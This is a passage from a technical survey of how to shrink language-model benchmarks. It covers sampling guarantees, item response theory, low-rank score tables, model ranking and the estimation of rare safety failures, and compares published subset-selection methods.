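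Leverage-score sampling is sensitivity sampling with these scores. It preserves the squared length of every vector in the space at once, with a relative error of at most ε, using on the order of d · log d/ε² draws. The guarantee therefore covers every model whose error vector lies in the space, including untested models. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) uses a version of this result with the error fixed at 1/2. For ten dimensions and a relative error of 10%, d · log d/ε² is about 2,300, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

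If the error vectors lay exactly in such a space, though, nobody would need to sample. Some set of d items would determine all the other entries, as items 1, 5 and 7 do in the example, so an evaluator could run those d items and calculate the full score without error. There are only 2^d patterns of right and wrong answers on d items, so the space can contain at most 2^d different error vectors. With ten dimensions, every model in the class would have one of at most 1,024 error vectors, which isn't plausible for a suite with thousands of items. A more realistic assumption is that each error vector is close to the space, with a residual.

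Leverage scores don't limit the error caused by the residual, because they depend only on the space. The fourth model in the eight-item example solved only item 1, so it made seven errors. The closest vector in the space has entries of 0.75 for items 1 to 4 and 1 for the others. Its squared length is 6.25, or 89% of the squared length of the model's error vector, which is 7. But items 1, 5 and 7, with weights of 4, 2 and 2, give an estimate of four errors, a relative error of 43%.

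The error in the estimated score depends on where the residual falls. Take a suite of 1,000 items and a subset of 100 items, each with a weight of 10. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 180 of which match a pattern in the space that the subset estimates perfectly. The other 20 are the residual. If they all fall outside the subset, the estimate is off by 2 points. If they all fall inside it, each counts ten times and the estimate is off by 18 points. A random draw makes the second case very unlikely for a model fixed in advance, but a guarantee for every model near the space still has to allow for it, unless the evaluator has reason to assume that residuals are spread evenly over the items.

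Repeated runs cause another difficulty because the squared length no longer equals the number of errors. If a model fails an item in 40% of its runs, the item adds 0.4 to the average number of errors per run but only 0.16 to the squared length.

No published paper appears to use sensitivity or leverage-score sampling to choose items from a language-model benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, and neither technique is among the main families of methods it describes. The closest method it describes uses question content to give informative items a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this with inverse-probability weights. A uniform guarantee would also need selection probabilities based on the worst case over a class of models.

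*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) uses leverage scores to pick varied text for training models, rather than to select test questions.

### Models of ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes each test-taker by an ability and each item by properties such as its difficulty. If models fit its simplest form, all the items could be put in order of difficulty, and every model would solve the items up to some point and fail all the harder ones. An evaluator with 1,000 items could then run every tenth one, see where a model starts to fail, and know its full score to within half a point. For models without any such order, running 100 items allowed an error of 45 points.

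A guarantee on relative error would be manageable too. The hardest item has a sensitivity of 1 because it could be a model's only error. A model that fails the second-hardest item also fails the hardest, so the second-hardest has a sensitivity of 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. For 1,000 items, the sensitivities add up to about 7.5.

Real models solve some hard items and miss some easy ones, so item response theory works with probabilities. Frick and colleagues write the probability that a test-taker with ability θ solves an item as

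P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−aθ + b)).

Here b reflects the item's difficulty, a measures how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. If c is zero for every item, this is the two-parameter model. Because the formula gives only probabilities, it doesn't rule out any response vector, and even a weak model could in principle solve every item. So the class of possible answers still has a total sensitivity of N, and only the expected scores are more orderly.

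Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for expected scores. They describe each model and each item by a vector, and set the probability of a right answer to a logistic function of the two vectors' dot product. They group items with similar vectors, keep one item from each group as its representative, and weight it by the size of the group. If every item's vector is within a distance r of its representative's, and no model's vector is longer than A, replacing an item with its representative changes the probability of a right answer by at most A·r/4, because the slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4. The expected score therefore changes by no more than that. With A = 4 and r = 0.1, the limit is 10 percentage points.

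This result covers untested models if they fit the logistic form and their vectors have length at most A. But evaluators compute scores from actual answers, and these scores vary around the expected score. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 equally weighted items correctly, its score on that subset has a standard deviation of 5 points, even if the theorem's error bound is zero.

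Frick and colleagues have actual coresets for item response theory, but these approximate the loss used to fit the model rather than a score. A standard method for fitting the two-parameter model alternates between adjusting the items' parameters with the abilities fixed and adjusting the abilities with the items' parameters fixed. Each step measures fit by adding up a loss for every observed answer, which is higher the less likely the current parameters make that answer. A query is therefore one possible setting of the parameters. For every setting, the coreset keeps the total loss within a factor of 1 ± ε of its value on the full data, so fitting the model to the coreset works almost as well as fitting it to all the data.

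In their experiments, Frick and colleagues reduced the number of test-takers and kept all the items, whereas an evaluator wants to do the reverse. Their largest simulation had 500,000 test-takers and 5,000 items. Using a coreset of 5,000 test-takers cut the fitting time from 6.5 days to 3.8 and changed the best total loss by less than 0.1%.

The theory also works with the roles exchanged, so it could select items for estimating a new model's ability. By one lemma, the leverage scores don't depend on the model's answers, because a wrong answer only flips the sign of an item's row in the data matrix. An evaluator who already knew the items' parameters could therefore set the sampling probabilities before the new model answered anything.

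The coreset would give an ability estimate that fits the new model's answers almost as well as possible. But turning that ability into a full score requires the fitted curves to be right for that model, which the theorem doesn't address. The coreset may also be larger than the suite. Frick and colleagues note that no coreset smaller than the data exists in general, and their bound on its size grows with μ, a measure of how lopsided the data are. For the two-parameter model, the bound is proportional to μ³/ε⁴, multiplied by logarithmic factors, where ε is the relative error. With μ = 2 and ε = 10%, μ³/ε⁴ alone is 80,000. In their data sets, μ was mostly between 2 and 20, but it became very large in cases such as an item that everyone or no one solved. For an evaluator, the equivalent case is a model that solves every item or none.

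For simple classifiers, a guarantee can cover every model in an infinite class. Alishahi and Phillips (2024), in *No Dimensional Sampling Coresets for Classification*, treat each data point as a list of numbers and each classifier as a set of weights on those numbers. Their loss is a smooth substitute for the error rate, plus a penalty of 1/k times the squared length of the weights. If the data have bounded size, a uniform sample of the order of k³/ε² points is enough for the guarantee to hold for every possible classifier, regardless of the number of data points or how many numbers describe each one.

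They also found that an earlier proof by Tolochinsky and colleagues for penalized costs of this kind wrongly used the dimension of the original costs, when the sensitivity theorem requires the dimension of the rescaled costs. To apply the corrected result to a benchmark, an evaluator would need to describe every item with a fixed set of numbers, and each language model's answers would have to follow from a simple weighting of those numbers. Even then, the guarantee would apply to the smooth cost and its penalty, not to the number of errors.

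### Evidence that benchmark scores are low-rank

A matrix has rank d if its rows are all weighted sums of d patterns. Several groups have found that tables of benchmark scores are approximately low-rank, which might seem to support the linear-space assumption.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and tried to recover them with matrices of different ranks, and rank 2 gave the smallest error. The main factor tracks general capability, and the other separates benchmarks by subject. Their prediction method, BenchPress, has a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores. They also tested it on 27 models, predicting each model's scores from only models released earlier and a few of its own scores. With five known scores, the median error was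 4.8 points. Half of the errors are larger than the median, so it gives little information about the worst cases.

In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation, but these parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks and only six models, so its rank can't exceed five once each benchmark's average is subtracted. Two factors would explain much of the variation in such a table even if its structure were weak.

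*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses much more complete data. For 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, two components explain 90% of the variance. Explaining the same share takes six components for 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and eight for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. The rank therefore depends on which benchmarks and models are in the table.

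Smola then chose a few benchmarks and used them to predict the others for new models. On MMLU, five subjects explained 92% of the variance in the remaining scores, almost exactly what the estimated correlations implied. On an older BenchPress table with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no selection method was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. For one method with five benchmarks, the estimated correlations implied that the predictions would explain 76% of the variance, but the predictions were slightly worse than always predicting the average. Smola's measure squares the errors, so large misses count for more than they do in a median. Smola's result and the median result can therefore both hold for similar data, and a uniform guarantee has to limit the large misses.

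Even strong evidence of this kind is about benchmark averages, whereas a benchmark subset consists of individual items. Averaging can produce a low-rank table of scores even when the item-level matrix is not low-rank. Suppose that models have abilities spread evenly between 30% and 70%, and that each model answers every item correctly with a probability equal to its ability, independently of its other answers. If each benchmark has 1,000 items, the table of benchmark averages is almost perfectly rank 1, and ability explains about 98% of the variance among models. In the item-level matrix, ability explains only about 5% of the variance, and the rest is chance.

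Ling and colleagues cite several studies that found a low effective dimension in item-level matrices, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work by Zhou and colleagues that used low rank among individual test examples to speed up evaluation by up to 20 times. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tests whether models' answers share more structure than a single skill would produce. It fits an item response model with one ability per model, simulates data from it, and checks whether further factors are stronger in the real matrix than in the simulations. Its subtitle lists shared seeds, shared prompts and a preference for certain answer letters as sources of such structure. These depend partly on how the evaluator runs the test, so a space fitted under one set of prompts may not suit another.

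Effective dimension also describes how well a few factors fit the models in the matrix, usually on average. A coreset guarantee would require a bound on the residual for every model in the class, including untested models.

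## Scores, rankings and rare failures need different guarantees

Whether an error bound is useful depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from the benchmark. An error of two points hardly matters for a rough estimate of a model's ability, but it can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores or hide every failure in a safety test.

### Scores on a nearly solved benchmark

If every model in the class gets at least a fraction r of the N items wrong, each item's sensitivity is at most 1/(rN), and the total sensitivity is at most 1/r. Every item has the same bound, so sensitivity sampling with these bounds is uniform sampling. (Bachem and colleagues give each item a weight of 1/N, which makes every sensitivity N times larger, so their bound for each item is 1/r.)

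With r = 0.2, the total sensitivity is at most 5. The formula from Hoeffding's inequality then gives 4,612 draws for one model at a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence. An additive error of 2 points requires the same number, because 10% of a 20% error rate is 2 points.

As r approaches zero, the same relative error corresponds to a smaller and smaller additive error, and the number of draws soars:

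| Model's error rate | 10% of it, in points | Draws by Hoeffding's inequality | Draws by the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4,612 | 1,537 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 73,778 | 7,299 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.8 million | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 184 million | 383,762 |

The last column is less conservative because it uses the actual variance of a model's answers. This variance is small if the model rarely errs, so the number of draws grows like 1/r instead of 1/r². Even so, for a model that scores 99% on a suite of 10,000 items, an evaluator needs to sample about 7,900 items without replacement.

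Many well-known benchmarks are now in this range. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models score above 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats top models as indistinguishable if their scores differ by at most 1.96 standard errors. It also warns that a tight cluster of low scores doesn't mean models have solved the task.

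On a saturated benchmark, an additive guarantee is easy to give but nearly useless. If every model scores between 96% and 100%, an evaluator can run no items, report 98% for all of them and never be off by more than two points. A relative guarantee on errors would distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one, but it needs most of the suite and depends on an assumption about future models. A subset sized for r = 20% loses its guarantee once someone releases a model with a 5% error rate.

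Solved items can still provide information if evaluators look at more than whether the answers are correct. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares models by judging pairs of their transcripts on items that the strongest reference models all answer correctly. The method's advantage shrinks as the number of reference models that must solve an item rises from three to eight. A coreset for the number of errors wouldn't preserve the information from these transcript comparisons, because the score matrix doesn't contain it.

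### The order of two models

If every estimate is within ε of the full score, the estimates are certain to rank two models correctly only if their full scores differ by more than 2ε. When ε is one point, models at 80% and 78% could both get an estimate of 79%, and with any larger ε their estimated order could be reversed. By the formula for a list of two models, guaranteeing their order this way requires about 21,900 items.

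This calculation allows for one estimate being too high while the other is too low. But if both models answer the same items, a sample that happens to be easy raises both scores, and much of the error cancels. The evaluator should therefore average the difference between the two models' scores on each item, which is 1, 0 or −1.

Suppose the models disagree on 10% of the items. For the scores to differ by 2 points, the better model must be the only one to succeed on 6% of the items, and the weaker model the only one on 4%. The variance of the difference on a random item is

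0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996,

and a 95% interval around a difference of 2 points excludes zero if the number of items is at least

1.96² · 0.0996/0.02² ≈ 957.

With a separate random sample for each model, the variances add up to 0.3316, and each model needs about 3,185 items.

Even with a sample of 957 items, the observed difference will be less than 2 points about half the time, and the interval will then usually include zero. An 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero requires about 1,950 items. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the models are equal. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a weighted subset for testing language models, compares two ways of prompting each of seven models. On one data set all seven intervals include zero, which the paper says doesn't establish that the prompts are equivalent. Each interval also covers only its own comparison, so on a leaderboard of 100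 models, which has 4,950 pairs, about 250 intervals would miss the true difference.

Ranking two models correctly takes fewer items than proving that the ranking is correct. In the example, 500 random items would put the two models in the right order about 92% of the time. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports a similar result for MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-item benchmark, where 500 random items correctly ranked models two points apart more than 90% of the time.

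They summarize a subset by the smallest gap in full scores at which it ranks pairs of models correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items from MMLU-Pro, none of the selection methods they tested reached 80% for gaps below 3.5 points. With 25 items and 32 models of 8 billion parameters each, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points, but 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart.

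A subset that estimates scores less accurately than a random sample can still rank models better. Yauney and colleagues found that, with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, a method called Anchor Points had larger errors in individual scores than random sampling, but it could reliably rank models whose scores were closer together than random sampling could.

### Rankings over many benchmarks

Some publishers shorten a suite by dropping whole benchmarks. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) ask how many benchmarks a "lite" version needs to represent the full suite's rankings. They treat each benchmark, or metric, as a voter that ranks m models, and define two properties a selection of benchmarks might have.

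Positional representation protects models from being under-represented. For a given group size g, it requires that if at least ℓ·g of the n metrics rank a model in the top r, at least ℓ of the selected metrics do too, for every model and every r. With g = 10, for example, a model that comes first on 23 of 100 metrics must come first on at least two of the selected ones. A greedy algorithm always finds a selection of order (n/g) · log m metrics, and no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

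Positional proportionality also rules out over-representation. For every model and every r, the fraction of metrics that rank the model in the top r must differ by at most ε between the full set and the selection. Some selection of at most (1/ε²) · log(2m) metrics always achieves this, and for some sets of rankings, that number can't be reduced by more than a constant factor. The property also keeps each model's average score within ε of its full-set value under any rule that awards between 0 and 1 point for each position. As before, the selection is certain to preserve the winner only if the winner's lead is more than 2ε.

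These bounds are loose at the scale of real suites. One case study in *Metritocracy* covers 120 models and 141 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. With natural logarithms and ε = 0.1, the bound is 548 metrics, almost four times the 141 available. For 24 metrics, the size of the existing BIG-bench Lite, the bound guarantees only that the fractions change by at most 48 percentage points. By searching the actual rankings, Procaccia and colleagues found smaller selections than BIG-bench Lite with a lower ε. Their guarantees apply only to the models already ranked, and the paper leaves new models as an open question.

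### Finding the best model

An evaluator who only wants the best model can stop testing the weak ones early. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) does this with a method called PULSE, which keeps a running estimate of each model's score, with a margin for uncertainty. At each step, it picks the model with the highest plausible score (the estimate plus the margin) and runs it on a random batch of new items.

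PULSE also predicts the missing answers with a low-rank model of the score matrix. The predictions may be biased, so it corrects for this using the difference between predicted and actual answers on the sampled items. This keeps the estimates unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

A theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of picking the best model within a fixed budget. The bound depends on the sum of 1/Δ² over the models, where Δ is the gap between a model's score and the best score. A model 2 points behind (Δ = 0.02) adds 2,500 to this sum, while one 20 points behind (Δ = 0.2) adds 25, so the models closest to the best one largely determine the budget needed.

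To find the best model 95% of the time in tests on existing models' answers, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard method without predictions. A version that treated the predictions as real answers did worst. PULSE has no fixed subset, because different models answer different items, and its scores for weaker models may be very imprecise.

### Rare failures in a fixed suite

Suppose a safety suite has 10,000 items and a model fails on 10 of them. An evaluator who draws 100 items uniformly at random will miss all 10 failures about 90% of the time and report a failure rate of zero. An additive guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

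Now suppose the evaluator suspects 200 of the items, perhaps because earlier models failed on them, and draws 50 items from these and 50 from the other 9,800, with replacement. To keep the estimate unbiased, each flagged draw gets a weight of 4 and each unflagged draw a weight of 196. The result depends on how many of the failures are among the flagged items:

| Sampling | Chance of finding no failure | Standard deviation of the estimated number of failures |
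|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no flags | 90% | 32 |
| Flags contain all 10 failures | 8% | 6 |
| Flags contain 8 of the 10 | 13% | 21 |
| Flags contain none | 95% | 44 |

Accurate flags greatly reduce the variance, but missing a few failures removes most of that reduction. With 8 of the 10 failures flagged, the other two produce 93% of the variance, because each would add 196 to the estimate if drawn.

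For rare failures, there is a simple test of whether this scheme pays. Let s be the share of items that are flagged and φ the share of failures among them. With half the draws on the flagged items, the variance is

2 · [s · φ + (1 − s) · (1 − φ)]

times the variance of uniform sampling. If fewer than half the items are flagged, this is below 1 only when the flags catch more than half of the failures.

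Real flags may not be that good. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected five responses to each of 5,694 safety prompts. They then trained a classifier to predict which prompts with no failures in those five responses would fail in a second run of 150 responses. The 10% of prompts that the classifier ranked highest contained 25.4% of these hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B.

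With s = 0.1 and φ = 0.254, taking half the draws from flagged items finds 68% more failures on average than uniform sampling, but raises the variance of the estimated failure rate by 39%. Even the split that minimizes the variance, with about 16% of the draws from flagged items, lowers it by only about 4%. Flags of this quality therefore help find examples to fix but barely help measure how common failures are. In the same experiment, going from 5 to 150 responses per prompt barely changed Qwen's rate of unsafe responses, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but doubled the number of prompts known to produce one, from 771 to 1,554.

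A more cautious approach is to sample some items only slightly more often than others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that inverse-probability weights did no better than uniform sampling on ordinary benchmarks, because a cheaper model's uncertainty often didn't match the tested model's. They instead sort items into five groups by the cheaper model's uncertainty and sample uniformly within each group. Their formula keeps the sampling rate in any group below 1.7 times the rate in any other, apart from rounding. On average, their method needed 23% fewer labels for the same precision.

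### Rare failures in repeated answers

A model may also fail on the same prompt only once in many thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74% of the requests.

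Finding no failures in a modest sample gives little information about such rates. If n responses contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.15% for 2,000 responses. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a model trained to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. Samples of 2,000 responses usually contained no insecure code, either before or after the training. Researchers needed a few hundred thousand responses to show that the training had made failures rarer.

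Importance sampling can reduce the number of responses needed, here by changing how they are generated instead of which items are drawn. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful response that the alteration made 100 times as likely counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 10 to 20 times fewer responses, their estimates matched those from direct sampling, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

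The altered model serves the same purpose as the flags and can be wrong in the same way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model produces, a few responses get enormous weights or the estimate falls towards zero. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting worked best on short code expressions, which fail in only one way, and was sometimes far off on longer functions, which fail in several. For these cases, they measure how fast the failure rate changes as they gradually undo the safety training, then extrapolate back to the trained model. Across 41 tests, 37 of their estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling.

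In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel from the original model rather than an altered one. They pause at intervals to group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to end in failure. They then copy responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some in the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it less precise.

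None of these methods corrects a faulty grader. If a model fails once in 1,000 responses and the grader also wrongly marks one good response in 1,000 as a failure, the estimated failure rate will be about twice the true rate, no matter how many responses the evaluator collects.

For severe harms, a developer may care most about the worst prompt, and a guarantee about the total number of failures doesn't identify it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the failure probability of each prompt in a small set, fit a curve to the ten highest, and extrapolate to the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

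## Subsets chosen from earlier models' answers

Many builders of benchmark subsets start from a matrix of earlier models' scores. They assume that models will continue to succeed and fail together on the same items, and therefore that a new model's answers to a few items show how it would do on the rest.

### New models as mixtures of earlier ones

Suppose a new model's score on every item equals the same weighted sum of M source models' scores:

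s(new, i) = a(1) · s(1, i) + … + a(M) · s(M, i).

A weighted subset's estimate and the full score are both sums over items, so the errors combine in the same way:

E(new) − F(new) = a(1) · [E(1) − F(1)] + … + a(M) · [E(M) − F(M)].

A subset that is exact for every source model is then exact for the new one. If the subset's score is off by at most two points for each source model, and the coefficients are positive and add up to 1, it is also off by at most two points for the new model.

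Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result about weighted sums, guarantees that some set of at most M items, with positive weights, exactly reproduces the full scores of all M source models. For 30 source models, 30 items are therefore always enough, even in a suite of 10,000. Because such a subset always exists, a subset's accuracy on the models used to choose it is weak evidence of its accuracy on any other model.

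The mixture assumption fails for models stronger than every source model. A mixture with positive coefficients that add up to 1 can't score higher than the best source model, so a stronger model needs other coefficients, and these can magnify errors. For example, if each of its item scores is twice a good source model's score minus a poor one's (0.8 where they scored 0.5 and 0.2), errors of two points for the source models could add up to six points for the stronger model. If every source model failed an item that the stronger model passes, no coefficients can reproduce its score on that item, because any weighted sum of zeros is zero.

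### Clusters of items that models answer alike

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, used six language classification tasks and 87 combinations of model and prompt. They recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer on each item, rescaled these probabilities, and measured how strongly they correlated across the source models for every pair of items. Their algorithm chooses anchor items to minimize the sum, over all items, of 1 − the correlation between the item and its closest anchor. Each anchor's weight is the number of items for which it is the closest anchor. A new model's score is the weighted average of its probabilities on the anchors.

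Two items can correlate perfectly even if every model scores lower on one of them. The weighted average may therefore rank models correctly without giving their accuracy, and Vivek and colleagues intended it only for ranking. They used ten random source models and ranked the other 77 combinations, measuring success by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the estimated order matches the true one and 0 if the two are unrelated. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. Averaged over subsets of 1 to 30 items, τ was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random items.

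Vivek and colleagues note that the method works only if the new models share the source models' correlations, and that they have no rigorous theory for choosing source models. For example, correlations among models of the older BERT family carried over poorly to other families. They also found that the anchors represented a small group of items badly, regardless of the number of anchors or the random seed. The estimate can be badly wrong for a new model that breaks the pattern of a large cluster, as with model D in the eight-item example.

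### Item response theory as a predictor

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted the clustering to right and wrong answers and added a second way to represent items, based on item response theory. They extended the two-parameter model from a single ability to a list of abilities θ for each model, with a matching list α of the abilities that each item requires:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−α · θ + β)),

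where β again reflects difficulty, and α · θ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The lists have at most 15 entries. Fitting this formula to the source models' answers gives α and β for every item, and the items with similar values form the clusters.

To score a new model, an evaluator runs it on the chosen items and finds the θ that best fits its answers. The formula then predicts the other items, and the estimated score is

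(1/N) · [right answers on the chosen items + the sum of P over all the other items].

If a model solves 70 of the 100 chosen items in a suite of 1,000, and P averages 0.66 over the other 900, its estimated full score is 66.4%. About nine tenths of that estimate comes from the fitted curves, so it can be wrong if the curves don't suit the new model.

Maia Polo and colleagues therefore average this prediction with the cluster-weighted score. The cluster-weighted score gets the share

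λ = b²/(b² + v),

where b is the typical error of the curves and v is the variance of the cluster-weighted score. If v is 0.0005, which is plausible for 100 items, a typical error of three points gives the clusters 64% of the weight, and one of one point gives them 17%. But they estimate b by fitting the curves to some source models and testing them on others. For a new model unlike any of these, b may be too small, and the formula then trusts the curves too much.

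They tested the method on four suites, using between 30 and 395 models for each. With 100 items per benchmark, the average error was about two points. On MMLU, where 100 items replaced about 14,000, the error exceeded four points for only one of 99 randomly chosen test models, a very weak one. The method also worked on the most recent quarter of the models and on 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance. Clusters based only on right and wrong answers did worse on the specialized models.

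The paper's theorem shows that if the formula is right and the items' true parameters are known, the prediction converges to the best possible one as the number of answered items grows without limit. It does not bound the error with 100 items or with estimated parameters. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that rapid gains in capability could cause errors, and they recommend regularly refitting the item parameters with newer models' answers. This requires running newer models on the whole suite.

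Kipnis and colleagues used item response theory differently in metabench, published in 2025. For a single ability, the Fisher information of an item measures how much an answer reveals about a model's ability:

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P),

where a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. The information is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. At a 95% chance of success, it is only about a fifth as large. According to Bowyer and colleagues, metabench divides the source models' range of abilities into as many intervals as there will be items, with equal numbers of models in each, and picks the most informative item for each interval. It then predicts the full score with a regression that allows curved relationships. This spreads the items over the whole range of source models, but a model far above that range would find all of them easy and reveal little about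 its ability.

### A test of eleven methods

By 2025 these methods had predicted full scores well, but mostly for models similar to those used to choose the items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 83 to 448 models per benchmark. They gave each method the source models' answers to every item, but each tested model's answers to only 50.

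They split the models into source models and test models in two ways, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The first split used a random three quarters of the models as source models and the rest as test models. The second used the weakest half as source models and the top 30% as test models, as when a developer evaluates a model that improves on earlier ones. The table gives the average error in points over all the benchmarks.

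| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso, a regression that keeps only 50 items | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Items and regression weights optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Random items, low-rank completion of the score matrix | 3.7 | 14.9 |
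| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response theory alone | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory averaged with clusters | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, corrected prediction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On similar models, careful item selection mattered less than the method used to predict the full score. Ridge regression predicts the full score as a constant plus a weighted sum of the model's scores on the chosen items. It picks the weights that best fit the source models, with a penalty on large weights. With 50 random items, it reduced the error of a plain average by a mean of 37% across the benchmarks, while the combined method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced it by 30%. Searching 10,000 random subsets for the best one increased the reduction only to 42%. The weighted average from *Anchor Points* had slightly higher error than a plain average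 of random items, and with 100 items its error was 25% higher.

On stronger models, the ranking of the methods almost reversed. Ridge regression on random items had an error of 13.6 points, about three times that of the plain average. With 200 items, its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's had fallen to 2.0. The plain average was about as accurate on strong models as on others because it doesn't use the source models.

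Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each tested model was to the source models. Two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of the items if their successes were independent. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method except the plain average tended to have larger errors for models with low similarity to the source models.

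In Zhang and colleagues' own averages, 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, while the best method gave 2.7 with 50. So they seem to go too far in concluding that, even on similar models, a random sample beats every other method if it has twice as many items.

### Why the errors grow as models improve

A hypothetical suite of 1,000 items, 600 easier and 400 harder, shows what goes wrong. The source models solve between 50% and 90% of the easier items and none of the harder ones, so their full scores range from 30% to 54%. A regression fitted to their answers predicts the full score as 0.6 times the share of easier items solved. It gives the harder items no weight because they do not distinguish the source models from one another.

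Now a new model solves all the easier items and half of the harder ones. Its full score is 80%, but the regression predicts 60%. It makes the same prediction for a model that solves all 1,000 items, so it can't rank the two models.

Clustering items by right and wrong answers puts all the harder items here in one cluster with a single representative, because they have the same response vector. The new model's estimated score is then 60% if it fails that item and 100% if it solves it. A plain average of 50 random items would typically be off by five or six percentage points.

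Real source models solve some of the harder items, so the errors in practice are smaller. But the example fits the comparison of 11 methods, where most regressions did far worse than the plain and weighted averages. An average must give some weight to every part of the suite, whereas a regression can ignore any part that didn't matter for the source models. Item response theory may have done better because its formula can predict more success for abler models, even on items that few models had solved.

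In coreset terms, these methods treat the source models as the query class. If the cost function counts right answers, the 400 harder items have a sensitivity of zero, like the item in the earlier six-item example that no model missed. A subset without them can therefore be a perfect coreset for the source models. But each stronger model adds a response vector outside that class, and its score may depend most on items that the source models' answers provided no basis for including. Evaluators usually want subsets for testing new models, so the query class they need increasingly differs from the one in their data.

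### Better items for the regression

Bowyer and colleagues accept the restriction to similar models and ask which items make the regression most accurate. They use a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which measures how much two quantities reveal about each other by their mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H is 1 bit for an item that half the source models solve and 0 for one that they all solve. An item's relevance is the mutual information between the source models' scores on it and their full scores. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already chosen. The algorithm starts with the most relevant item and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. If the same 15 of 30 models solve two items, both may be relevant, but once the algorithm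 has chosen one, the other has the highest possible redundancy with it.

Kernel ridge regression then predicts the full score. It assigns weights to pairs of items as well as to single items, because solving both items in a pair may indicate a higher full score than their separate weights imply. A subset of 60 items has 1,770 pairs, far more than the number of source models, so many sets of weights would fit the source models equally well. The penalty on large weights picks one of these sets.

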